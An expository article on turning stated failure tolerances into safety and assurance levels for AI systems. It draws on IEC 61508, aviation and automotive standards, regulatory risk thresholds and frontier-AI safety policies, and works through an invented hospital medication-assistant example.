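# Setting AI assurance levels from stated failure tolerances when failure modes are unknown

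## Tolerances, assurance levels and kinds of failure

In fields such as aviation and industrial process control, safety engineers often begin with a tolerance, which is the most harm or downtime that whoever sets it will accept over a given period or number of uses. They convert the tolerance into an assurance level, which determines how rigorously they must design, test and document the system, and then collect the evidence required for that level. It is unclear whether this procedure works for AI, because an AI system can fail in ways that nobody listed beforehand, that build up over months, or that the people relying on it cannot see.

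An exact tolerance can still be a poor choice. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avizienis and colleagues (2004) give the example of a system meant to replace the ageing US air traffic control computers. Its first specification allowed 3 seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 allowed 5 minutes. Avizienis and colleagues class needlessly strict requirements as specification faults because they raise costs and can make a project fail.

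### An invented hospital deployment

In this example, which uses invented figures, a hospital has an AI assistant draft 100,000 medication orders a year, and a pharmacist checks every draft before it takes effect. The hospital states two tolerances. On average, no more than 1 seriously harmful order a year may reach a patient. The assistant may also be out of service for at most 8.76 hours a year, which is 0.1% of the year's 8,760 hours, or 99.9% availability.

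The tolerance of 1 harmful order a year applies to orders that reach patients, and the pharmacist stops most harmful drafts before they do. Suppose the pharmacist misses 1 harmful draft in 5. The assistant may then produce at most 5 harmful drafts a year, or 5 in 100,000 orders, because on average 1 of those 5 will reach a patient.

This allowance is an average, so a single year with 2 harmful orders does not prove that the hospital has exceeded its tolerance. The allowance also depends on both the pharmacist's miss rate and the hospital's tolerance. If the assistant's mistakes become harder to spot, the allowance shrinks even if the tolerance stays the same.

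### Hazards, failures and the case for a system

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the best-known standard for turning tolerances into levels. It covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a plant before a tank overflows. The standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. It distinguishes a hazardous event, which may result in harm, from a harmful event, which does. In the hospital, a draft with a dangerous dose is a hazardous event. It becomes a harmful event if the pharmacist misses the error and the patient is harmed.

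Others define harm more widely. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, adds undesirable effects on society and on the success of a mission. The choice of definition changes how many harms are counted. For example, an order that keeps a patient in bed for a needless extra day might count under the wide definition but not the narrow one.

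A system fails when its service departs from correct service, and a failure mode is a particular way of failing. Avizienis and colleagues judge correctness by the system's intended function, even where the written specification describes that function badly. An assistant that follows every dosing rule it was given can still fail if the rules left out patients with kidney disease. People may discover such a failure only through its consequences, and they may disagree about whether it was a failure.

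An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe it as a hierarchy of claims. Observations, measurements and experiments support the lowest claims, and arguments connect those to the claims above them, up to a single top claim. For the hospital, the top claim might be that the assistant produces no more than 5 harmful drafts a year. Lower claims would cover how well it handles children's doses, drug interactions and incomplete records, each with its own test results. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. It holds only for a given use in a given environment, so a case based on adult surgical wards would not cover a children's hospital.

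### Three things called levels

An integrity level specifies how dependable a safety function must be. IEC 61508 defines four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), each covering a band of failure rates, with SIL 4 the most demanding. Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)* reproduces the standard's definition of the quantity these levels grade, which is the probability that a system performs its required safety functions under all the stated conditions within a stated period.

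An assurance level grades how much evidence and scrutiny support a claim about a system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The level describes the auditor's confidence in the conclusion, so an auditor could in principle report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Most of the paper's examples are favourable findings, because companies can usually fix problems before an audit report appears, which makes it easy to misread a high AAL as a mark of safety. Brundage and colleagues discovered late in their work that someone else had already used "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning.

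A risk tier is a range of expected harm for which people set safeguards in advance. For instance, a hospital might require a human to check every output of any software that could cause a death. Avizienis and colleagues describe a closely related practice in dependability engineering, where engineers rank failure modes by severity and set a maximum acceptable probability for each severity level. The levels range from minor failures, whose harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic failures, whose harm is orders of magnitude larger than that benefit.

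An invented example shows how the three grades differ. A program sorts a hospital's incoming letters by department. Assessors compare its work with the correct department for every letter over a full year and find that it misfiles one in eight. The assurance level is high because there is hardly any doubt about that figure. The program could meet only a low integrity level, if any. The risk tier is also low because a letter sent to the wrong office causes only a short delay. If the hospital then uses the same program for reports of dangerous drug reactions, the risk tier rises sharply even if the error rate stays the same.

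Integrity and assurance are easy to confuse because both can be expressed as probabilities. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, illustrate the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts a sunny day, and past records show that such predictions come true 95% of the time. That figure describes the reliability of the forecasting and is separate from any probability in the forecast. Similarly, "at most 5 harmful drafts in 100,000" describes the assistant, while "95% confident" describes the case for that claim. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* separates the two into one argument that the risks are under control and another giving the reasons to believe the first.

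The failure rate a decision-maker should expect depends on how much doubt the assessor has. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) calculated this effect for a system whose most likely probability of failure was 3 in 1,000 demands, in the middle of the SIL 2 band. They varied the uncertainty around that figure. A failure probability cannot be below zero but can be far above the best guess, so wider uncertainty raises the average. Once confidence that the system was in SIL 2 or better dropped below about 67%, the average failure probability was in the weaker SIL 1 band.

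Bloomfield and colleagues also put a nuclear-industry case study to 12 experts. Three had strong doubts and gave the system a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it met SIL 2 or better, yet their judgements implied an average failure probability of about 1 in 100, on the border with SIL 1. The experiment is small, and they use it mainly to show that a lopsided spread of belief is plausible. The same arithmetic applies to the hospital because it stated its tolerance as an average. If its best guess is exactly 5 harmful drafts a year and the uncertainty around that guess is lopsided in the same way, it should expect more than 5. A decision to deploy therefore raises the questions of how much confidence it requires and how much the argument provides. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, treat both as equally in need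 of an answer.

### From tolerance to monitoring in five steps

Going from a failure tolerance to a working system takes five steps, and each relies on an assumption that may not hold for AI.

1. State a tolerance. This assumes that people can list the harms they want to limit. Engineers have systematic ways of doing so. One of them, HAZOP, takes each output of a system and asks what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI the prompts may also have to include "is a lie" and "is biased", and they warn that even the best methods of hazard analysis are imperfect. They cite a study of a machine-learning system for monitoring prescription drugs in which a fresh analysis turned up hazards that nobody had previously recognised.

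2. Convert the tolerance into a level. This assumes that people can count the harms. The figure of 5 harmful drafts means something only if two pharmacists looking at the same draft would agree on whether it was seriously harmful. The conversion also needs an agreed rule. Car electronics and aircraft software have standards that set the amount of rigour for a given risk, but Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has none, so developers must decide for themselves how much is enough.

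3. Gather the evidence that the level demands. This assumes that testers recognise a failure when one is in front of them. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a statistical test is only as good as whatever decides whether each trial passed. The trials must also match the operating profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that the system meets in use.

4. Deploy the system. This assumes that harm will go on arriving at the rate the tests suggested. Kapusta and colleagues expect the performance of AI systems to change after deployment, through updates and further learning or because the circumstances of use shift. A hospital that changes its list of stocked drugs has altered the assistant's task without touching the assistant.

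5. Watch for breaches of the tolerance. This assumes that someone recognises harm when it happens, and soon enough to act. The time between the start of a failure and that recognition is the detection time. The pharmacist's log of rejected drafts is a tempting measure, but it records the errors that the pharmacist caught. The hospital's tolerance concerns the ones that got past.

Recognition matters more than the other assumptions because it allows people to repair earlier mistakes. Civil aviation depends on this. Airlines and manufacturers report incidents promptly, investigators examine them, and regulators order corrections or, in extreme cases, ground a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults this way makes an aircraft type significantly safer over the long run, even when some repairs are imperfect. Similarly, the hospital can recover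 from an incomplete list of hazards or a drifting failure rate only if someone notices the first few failures.

### How failures show themselves

In a fail-stop failure, the system halts and others can tell that it has halted. In a silent failure, the system keeps running and gives wrong results without signalling it. In a gradual failure, the system worsens so slowly that no single moment counts as the failure.

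If the assistant's server goes down and the screen shows an error message, staff write orders by hand and the outage counts against the 8.76 hours. A draft with a plausible-looking dose that is ten times too high doesn't count as an outage, so availability can be 100% in a year when the assistant exceeds its allowance of harmful drafts many times over. The hospital therefore needs two tolerances. Failure can also be both gradual and silent, as when drafts for one group of patients get slightly worse each month but each still looks normal.

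The literature uses these names inconsistently. Avizienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output, which is nearly the opposite of the meaning given above. They call a wrong result without a warning an "unsignaled failure". They add that the mechanisms for detecting failures can themselves fail, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real loss of function. They also describe software ageing, in which leaked memory or accumulated rounding errors slowly degrade the performance of conventional software. An AI system can also fail gradually when the program stays the same but the patients and drugs change.

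Failures can also be classified by cause. Random failures come from wear or chance, as when a power supply burns out, while systematic failures come from design and recur whenever their conditions recur. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argue that systematic failures are still uncertain, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will trigger them or when those inputs will turn up. They therefore reject the view, once held by some software experts, that the systematic nature of program failures makes reliability figures meaningless. IEC is more guarded. It holds that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but it allows a developer who meets all of the standard's requirements to claim to have reached the target failure rate. Nearly all the assistant's harmful drafts would be systematic failures, so the hospital's allowance sets a number for the kind of failure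 where IEC considers numbers least secure.

A listed failure mode of unknown frequency is different from a mode that nobody has listed. The hospital may know that the assistant sometimes misplaces a decimal point without knowing how often. Staff can find out by checking the decimal points in a sample of drafts. But suppose that, after an update, the assistant begins to carry over allergy notes from the previous patient's record, which nobody has thought of as a possibility. Staff who count only known error types will find no cases of it, however many drafts they sample. The allowance of 5 harmful drafts a year covers both kinds of failure, so adding up the failures from listed modes cannot show that the hospital has stayed within it.

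## Stating how much harm or downtime is acceptable

A tolerance for harm pairs a severity with a likelihood. For example, the hospital accepts an average of at most 1 seriously harmful order a year. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call such a limit a risk threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They reviewed how regulators in other industries write these limits and asked whether developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, could use them. Severity and likelihood can each be a number, a range such as 1–5%, or a word such as "severe", though regulators seem to use purely verbal limits very rarely.

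A limit also needs a scope. Aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. A narrower scope needs a smaller number because it covers less of the total risk. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to allow a rocket launch a risk level of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: flying debris, toxic gas and blast. It later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the three.

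The hospital must similarly decide whether to count harm that appears a month after a patient goes home, and whether to count an error that the doctor would have made anyway. Koessler and colleagues suggest settling the second question with a legal test of whether the harm would have happened but for the AI model.

### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and flood defence

The US nuclear limits in this table come from Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares AI with four older industries. The rest come from Koessler and colleagues.

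| Industry | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear power | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in a million per reactor-year |
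| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 10 people | 1 in 100,000 per year |

Core damage can occur without hurting anyone, so the US limit on it applies to a hazardous event rather than to harm. The hospital's allowance of 5 harmful drafts a year is the same kind of limit. Koessler and colleagues point out that the likelihood of such events is usually easier to estimate than the likelihood of harm, but that a limit on events is harder to set than a limit on harm.

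A single pair of numbers does not distinguish between one accident that kills 100 people and 100 accidents that kill one person each. Regulators therefore often draw a curve on an F/N diagram, which plots the frequency of accidents (F) against the number of deaths (N). If an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, the expected number of deaths is the same for accidents of every size. The Dutch nuclear limit is stricter about large accidents, requiring an accident with ten times the deaths to be a hundred times rarer. The maximum probability per year is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Dutch flood policy also uses a curve of deaths against frequency as a target for 2050, and the US Bureau of Reclamation plots its guidelines for dams in the same way.

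These limits vary widely by industry and country. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Regulators agree more closely on the risk to one individual, for which many use 1 in a million a year. However, most appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, so the agreement is weak evidence that the number is right. Few have derived a limit by weighing costs against benefits. Maritime regulators tried, using airline revenues to estimate how much benefit to society outweighs the risk of one death. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI because a company's revenue may not reflect benefits such as basic scientific discoveries.

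### Reducing a risk that is already tolerable

British regulators often use two limits for risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and a risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. A risk between them is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means that the burden of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Process-safety consultants complain that industry misunderstands such targets. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that a risk between the limits isn't tolerable just because it falls below the upper one.

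The courts have said little about what "reasonably practicable" means, and Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), relies on one key case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The case concerned whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road, and the Court of Appeal held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it. HSE sometimes does this weighing in money. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gave a benchmark of about £1 million for preventing one death, with higher values for risks that people especially dislike. HSE treats the result as only one factor in its decisions.

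Under ALARP, the hospital should keep reducing harm where reasonably practicable, even after meeting its tolerance of 1 harmful order a year. For example, it should install a cheap dose alert if the alert could prevent half of the remaining harm. Critics say ALARP is vague and discourages innovation. It is especially vague for new technology, because people usually judge what is practicable by established good practice, and there is little of that for deployed AI.

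### What one year's count can show

Suppose the hospital's true average is exactly 1 seriously harmful order a year, which just meets its tolerance. If each of its many orders carries a tiny, independent chance of serious harm, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is m, the probability of exactly k harmful orders is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!. With an average of 1, the probabilities of none and of exactly one are each about 37%, which leaves about 26% for 2 or more. A hospital that just meets its tolerance will therefore record 2 or more harmful orders in about one year in four, so one such year can't show a breach.

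A year within the tolerance is just as inconclusive. If the true average were 2 harmful orders a year, twice the tolerance, the hospital would still record 0 or 1 in about 41% of years.

The errors may not be independent, because most of them would be systematic failures. One flaw could harm ten patients in one year after nine years without harm, and the average over the decade would still be one a year. A tolerance stated as an average should therefore include the period over which the hospital will judge it. The hospital may also want a separate limit on the harm from any one flaw.

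### Downtime and impact tolerances

Availability is the share of time a system is in service. Over the long run, it equals the average running time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the average repair time. A system that runs for 999 hours and then takes 1 hour to repair has 99.9% availability, and so does a system that runs for 9,990 hours and takes 10 hours to repair. A busy ward would find the 10-hour outage much harder to cope with. Engineers therefore often add a recovery time objective, a target for how quickly service should return after an outage. The hospital has not set one, so its tolerance of 8.76 hours a year would permit a single outage that lasts all night.

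*SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021), from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, requires banks and insurers to set an impact tolerance for each of their important services. This is the maximum disruption from a single outage that the firm can tolerate, measured in time and, where useful, in other quantities such as the number of interrupted transactions. To find it, a firm can imagine that a service has been down for a day, ask whether this would endanger the firm or the financial system, and then consider longer outages. If the danger begins after five days, the firm sets its tolerance at five days or less.

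When setting the tolerance, the firm must assume that the disruption has already happened. The Prudential Regulation Authority tells firms to ignore its cause, its probability and the likely frequency of such disruptions. A bank can therefore state an impact tolerance without knowing whether the next outage will come from a flood, a software update or a fault that nobody has thought of. Causes matter later, because someone has to devise the "severe but plausible scenarios" in which the firm tests whether it can stay within its tolerance.

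### Applying impact tolerances to harm

The hospital could write a tolerance for harm in the same form. It would assume that the assistant has started producing harmful drafts for some unknown reason, and state how many patients those drafts may reach before someone stops the assistant. This tolerance requires no list of failure modes, and it would limit the damage from a single flaw that harms many patients in one year.

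Staff usually notice an outage at once, so they know when a two-hour limit starts. They may not notice a run of harmful orders, such as wrong doses, for weeks, and the limit is useless if nobody knows it has started.

Firms can also repair much of the damage that an outage does. Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2025), a guide for insurers, treats short-lived trouble with no financial loss as inconvenience, and its category of harm includes losses that the firm can make good. But nobody can undo a fatal dose, so if the hospital would not accept even one death from a flaw, no recovery time is short enough to guarantee that it stays within its tolerance. A limit on recovery time works better for harm that builds up with exposure, such as harm from a slightly excessive dose that becomes dangerous after a month.

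The two kinds of tolerance can also conflict. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that continuing a service can do more damage than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot be sure its data are correct. It says impact tolerances should not force firms into inappropriate actions. In the hospital, staff who suspect the assistant of making dosing errors can switch it off, but every hour without it counts towards the 8.76 hours. The hospital should tell them in advance that preventing harm comes first, or they may leave the assistant running to protect its availability figure.

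### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers have mostly set limits on what their models can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues argue that they should also set limits on risk, because those concern the harm itself. If a company measures different risks in deaths or dollars, it can divide its safety budget sensibly between risks such as cyberattacks and biological attacks. If it commits to a limit before it sees the risk estimate, it will find it harder to accept any estimate afterwards, however high. Regulators could also set a limit and let companies find the best way to meet it.

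Their main caveat is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. Companies know most about their models, but governments hold the intelligence about possible attackers. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors could each estimate one stage of an attack, such as acquiring a biological weapon or releasing it. This would make the final figure harder to manipulate, but it would not reveal a route to harm that nobody had thought of, because all the assessors would work from the same list of stages.

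Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, which are the model capabilities that trigger extra safeguards. Companies would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model, with the risk estimate as a secondary input.

### What developers and EU rules state today

Developers' published policies fall well short of stating clearly how much harm is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On setting a risk tolerance, Meta's policy scored 22%, OpenAI's 16% and xAI's 13%. The other nine scored below 10%.

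Some of the policies describe a level of severity. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither says what probability of such an outcome it would accept, and none of the 12 developers combines severity with probability in its tolerance or documents how it set that tolerance.

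Stelling and colleagues scored published policies, so they could not credit good practice that a company keeps private. They checked whether a commitment existed, which reveals little about its quality, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. But finding that the policies lack stated probabilities takes much less judgement than assigning percentage scores, since anyone can check the policies.

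Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), developers following the Code must apply criteria for accepting risk and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that miss some of a model's capabilities, and safeguards that people get around. However, the Code lets developers express risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", so they can follow it without stating a numerical probability.

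### Capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk

Safety regulators often use a substitute for risk. In 2001, HSE described how Britain limited the concentration of harmful substances in the air workers breathed, using concentration as a substitute for the risk of disease. An expert committee first decided whether it could identify a level with minimal risk to health from the evidence. For some substances, including many that cause cancer, it could not reliably do so. A second committee then recommended a limit based on what good workplace practice could achieve, taking costs into account.

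Exposure limits are useful because scientists have evidence linking concentration to disease. The link between an AI model's capabilities and actual harm is much weaker. Ziosi and colleagues note that capability thresholds mainly show that harm is possible, and often ignore how likely it is or what attackers are doing. Stelling and colleagues scored developers' policies on their reasoning that thresholds and safeguards would keep the remaining risk within the developer's tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, and half of the developers scored 10% or less. Most of the policies also had little or nothing on monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled, which can make a threshold too lenient even if the model stays the same.

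Capability thresholds are also better suited to dangers that come from what a model can do, such as helping someone build a weapon. The hospital's danger is that its assistant will do its job unreliably, so a more capable assistant might well be safer.

### Accepting risk on other people's behalf

The hospital benefits when the assistant saves staff time, but patients suffer if it makes mistakes. Koessler and colleagues argue that when the harm falls on outsiders, regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set limits and better incentives to set them well. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, whereas AI companies mainly govern themselves. One objection is that regulators know less about AI models than the companies do. Koessler and colleagues concede that regulators would need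 considerable expertise and perhaps their own risk estimates. They add that companies already decide how much risk the public will bear whenever they release a model, even if they never state a figure.

Whoever sets the limit must also decide how to share the risk fairly. HSE describes an equity-based approach in which no individual may face more than a fixed maximum risk, whatever the benefits to others. The hospital's tolerance sets no such maximum, so the hospital could meet its target of 1 harmful order a year even if almost all the harm fell on patients with kidney disease. A separate limit for each group of patients would prevent this. US rules for oil and gas facilities similarly set stricter limits for vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

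The public may also want more protection than they would seem to need given how rarely harm occurs. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, the British government introduced licences for companies that run certain adventure activities, even though deaths had been rare. The public supported this when consulted. HSE says this is because society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take young people on them. Patients may expect the same standard of software that helps choose their medicines, and the hospital can't learn that from its error rate.

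### Harms that are hard to measure

Some harms have no obvious unit. Ziosi and colleagues cite discrimination and human rights violations as harms that are hard to estimate even roughly. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators and companies may want to start with harms that are easier to measure, such as deaths, while developing ways to measure the others. If those methods are never developed, the tolerance will cover only the harms that were easy to measure.

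According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, British regulators can classify a risk as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable whether or not anyone can quantify it. HSE also uses qualitative estimates when it can't put a price on a benefit. When the uncertainty is large, it may give more weight to how bad the consequences would be than to how likely they are.

A verbal tolerance is useful if different people would apply it the same way. "No severe discrimination" fails this test because people disagree about what is severe. The hospital could instead say that no ethnic group may have a higher rate of missed pain relief than another group with the same condition, which staff can check. Meta's qualitative tolerance scored 75% because it describes specific outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.

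### Tolerable risks that add up

Suppose 100 hospitals adopt the same assistant and each tolerates 1 seriously harmful order a year. Together they have accepted an average of 100 a year, although nobody has decided that 100 is acceptable. The risks within one AI system can also add up to a total that nobody has decided is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers tend to judge each risk separately and often have no stated criteria for judging the total.

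One solution is to set the total first and then divide it among the risks, as the FAA's single limit for rocket launches allows. This is easiest when all the risks are measured in the same unit and do not make each other worse. AI risks range from deaths to financial losses to discrimination, and it is unclear how to add them. Ziosi and colleagues also leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

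The assistant might also prevent errors that doctors would otherwise have made. Some safety engineers accept a new risk if they have achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere, so the 100 hospitals could argue they have made patients safer overall. To support that claim, they would need to know how many harmful orders doctors wrote before the hospitals introduced the assistant, and such comparisons become misleading if the baseline keeps shifting. They would also need someone to look at all 100 hospitals together. If one faulty update harmed one patient at each hospital, every hospital would record just 1 harmful order that year and conclude it had met its tolerance.

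## Converting a tolerance into a required level

A tolerance such as "one overflow in 10,000 years" applies to a whole plant. An engineer designing a single shutdown system needs to know how reliable that system must be. This depends on how often the tank would overfill without it and what other safeguards are in place. IEC 61508 has a procedure for working this out and expressing the answer as a Safety Integrity Level (SIL).

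### From hazards to a SIL

Engineers analyse the equipment's hazards, estimate how often each hazardous event would occur without safeguards, and set a tolerable frequency for each event. They then account for the risk reduction from existing safeguards, such as alarms and relief valves, and assign the remaining reduction needed to a new safety function. The more risk reduction that function must provide, the higher its safety integrity level (SIL).

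Suppose, with invented figures, that a tank's ordinary controls would let it overfill once every 2 years. Operators who hear an alarm prevent 9 in 10 of these events, so the automatic shutdown has to act about once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. The company tolerates one overflow in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. The automation company Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces IEC's formula for a safeguard that rarely has to act:

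PFDavg = h / d

PFDavg is the average probability that the safeguard fails when needed, h is the tolerable frequency of the hazardous event, and d is the frequency of demands on the safeguard. For the tank, 0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002, so the shutdown may fail at most once in 500 demands (SIL 2). Without the credit for the alarm, it could fail at most once in 5,000 demands (SIL 3). The credit is justified only if the alarm and the shutdown fail independently.

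Engineers can also use other methods to determine a SIL. IEC describes several in part 5 of the standard, but presents them as illustrations of general principles and not as a definitive account.

The standard has two sets of target failure rates:

| Level | Probability of failure per demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
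| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains which set to use. A safety function is in low demand mode if it has to act no more than once a year, and in high demand mode if it has to act more often. In continuous mode, it keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation.

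Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, explain why the frequency of demands on a safeguard matters. A rarely used safeguard can be broken for months without causing harm, so engineers want to know the probability that it will be broken when it is needed. If demands are frequent or constant, a failure may lead directly to a hazardous event, so engineers want to know how often the safeguard fails. Lundteigen and Rausand question whether one demand a year is a reasonable boundary between the two cases.

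The two sets of targets roughly agree at that point. A safeguard that faces one demand a year and fails 1 time in 10,000 allows an average of one hazardous event in 10,000 years. That is one event in about 88 million hours, close to the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, which is one in 100 million hours.

### Counting failures per order or per hour

In the invented hospital example, the assistant is allowed 5 harmful drafts in 100,000 orders. This looks like SIL 4 on the per-demand scale. But 5 harmful drafts spread over the 8,760 hours in a year average about 0.00057 per hour. That is 57 times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1, so the allowance doesn't meet any SIL on the per-hour scale.

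The per-hour scale is the right one because the per-demand figures assume rare demands, and 100,000 orders a year is far more than one demand a year. A SIL 4 safeguard that acts once a year should fail less than once in 10,000 years, whereas the assistant may fail five times a year. Even SIL 1 on the per-hour scale would require fewer than one harmful draft in about 11 years.

A failure rate per order describes the quality of the assistant's work. If the hospital doubles its orders, that rate stays the same but the harm per year doubles. The same rate might therefore satisfy a small clinic's yearly tolerance but not a large hospital's. Calling the assistant "SIL 4" based on its per-order rate would hide this difference.

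It would also misuse the term, because SILs apply to safety functions. The assistant drafts orders, which creates the hazard, and the pharmacist's check is the safeguard. The comparison helps explain the numbers, but it couldn't support a claim that the assistant complies with IEC 61508.

### Levels for aircraft and cars

The guideline DO-178C defines five design assurance levels (DALs) for aircraft software. *AI-DAL* (Cox, 2024) explains that engineers assign them according to the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft, its crew and its passengers. Level A covers failures that could cause deaths or the loss of the aircraft, and Level E covers failures with no effect on safety. Engineers do not consider the probability of the failure when they choose the level.

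For cars, the standard ISO 26262 has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), with D the most demanding. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

- severity, from 1 for light or moderate injuries to 3 for injuries that people may not survive
- exposure, from 1 for very unlikely situations to 4 for highly likely ones
- controllability, from 1 if the situation is simple to control to 3 if it is difficult or impossible to control

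A table in the standard assigns an ASIL to each combination of the three ratings. It gives the same result as adding them: a total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Hazards with lower totals need no ASIL. For example, an airbag inflating without a crash is an ASIL D hazard, and the failure of both rear lights is an ASIL A hazard.

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, compares the approximate failure rates that go with each scheme:

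| Failures per hour | IEC 61508 | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | | | DAL A |
| 1 in 100 million | SIL 4 | ASIL D | |
| 1 in 10 million | SIL 3 | ASIL B and C | DAL B |
| 1 in a million | SIL 2 | ASIL A | |
| 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1 | | DAL C |
| 1 in 1,000 | | | DAL D |

Lohn intends these figures as a rough guide and concedes that treating the levels simply as tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice.

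The car industry's method would give the hospital's assistant a high level. The assistant would get the top severity rating because a wrong dose can kill, and the top exposure rating because it drafts orders all day. The result would be ASIL B, C or D, depending on how well the assessor thinks the pharmacist can control the assistant's mistakes. Lohn expects this judgement of control to become stricter for cars as they become more automated, because drivers will be less able to step in.

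### Rigour in place of a measured rate

A manufacturer can test thousands of identical valves, count how many stick, and compare the result with a SIL's target rate. This works because valves fail partly at random. Software failures are systematic, so every copy fails under the same conditions.

For software, the level determines how rigorous development must be. Developers apply stricter techniques at higher levels, and an assessor certifies that they have done so. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, calls this approach "production excellence". When a hospital buys "SIL 3 software", the label normally means that the supplier followed the development practices required for SIL 3. Because SIL 3 also has a numerical failure rate, fewer than 1 in 10 million per hour, the hospital might wrongly assume that someone has measured the software's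 failures and confirmed that rate.

Lohn quotes DO-178C as warning that nobody can quantify the likelihood of software errors in the same way as random hardware failures. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, says the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. IEC is similarly cautious but lets compliant developers claim the target rate.

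Researchers disagree about whether rigour justifies that claim. Cox cites commercial aviation's rate of 0.80 accidents per million flights in 2023, and lists certification, standard operating procedures and a strong safety culture among the reasons for it. But we can't tell from the accident rate how much software development contributed. Lohn notes that certifying bodies have themselves funded research into alternatives, and thinks the existing methods have held up well against them. Khlaaf also considers the methods effective for conventional software, but warns that following the recommended techniques alone won't adequately eliminate failures, especially in complex systems.

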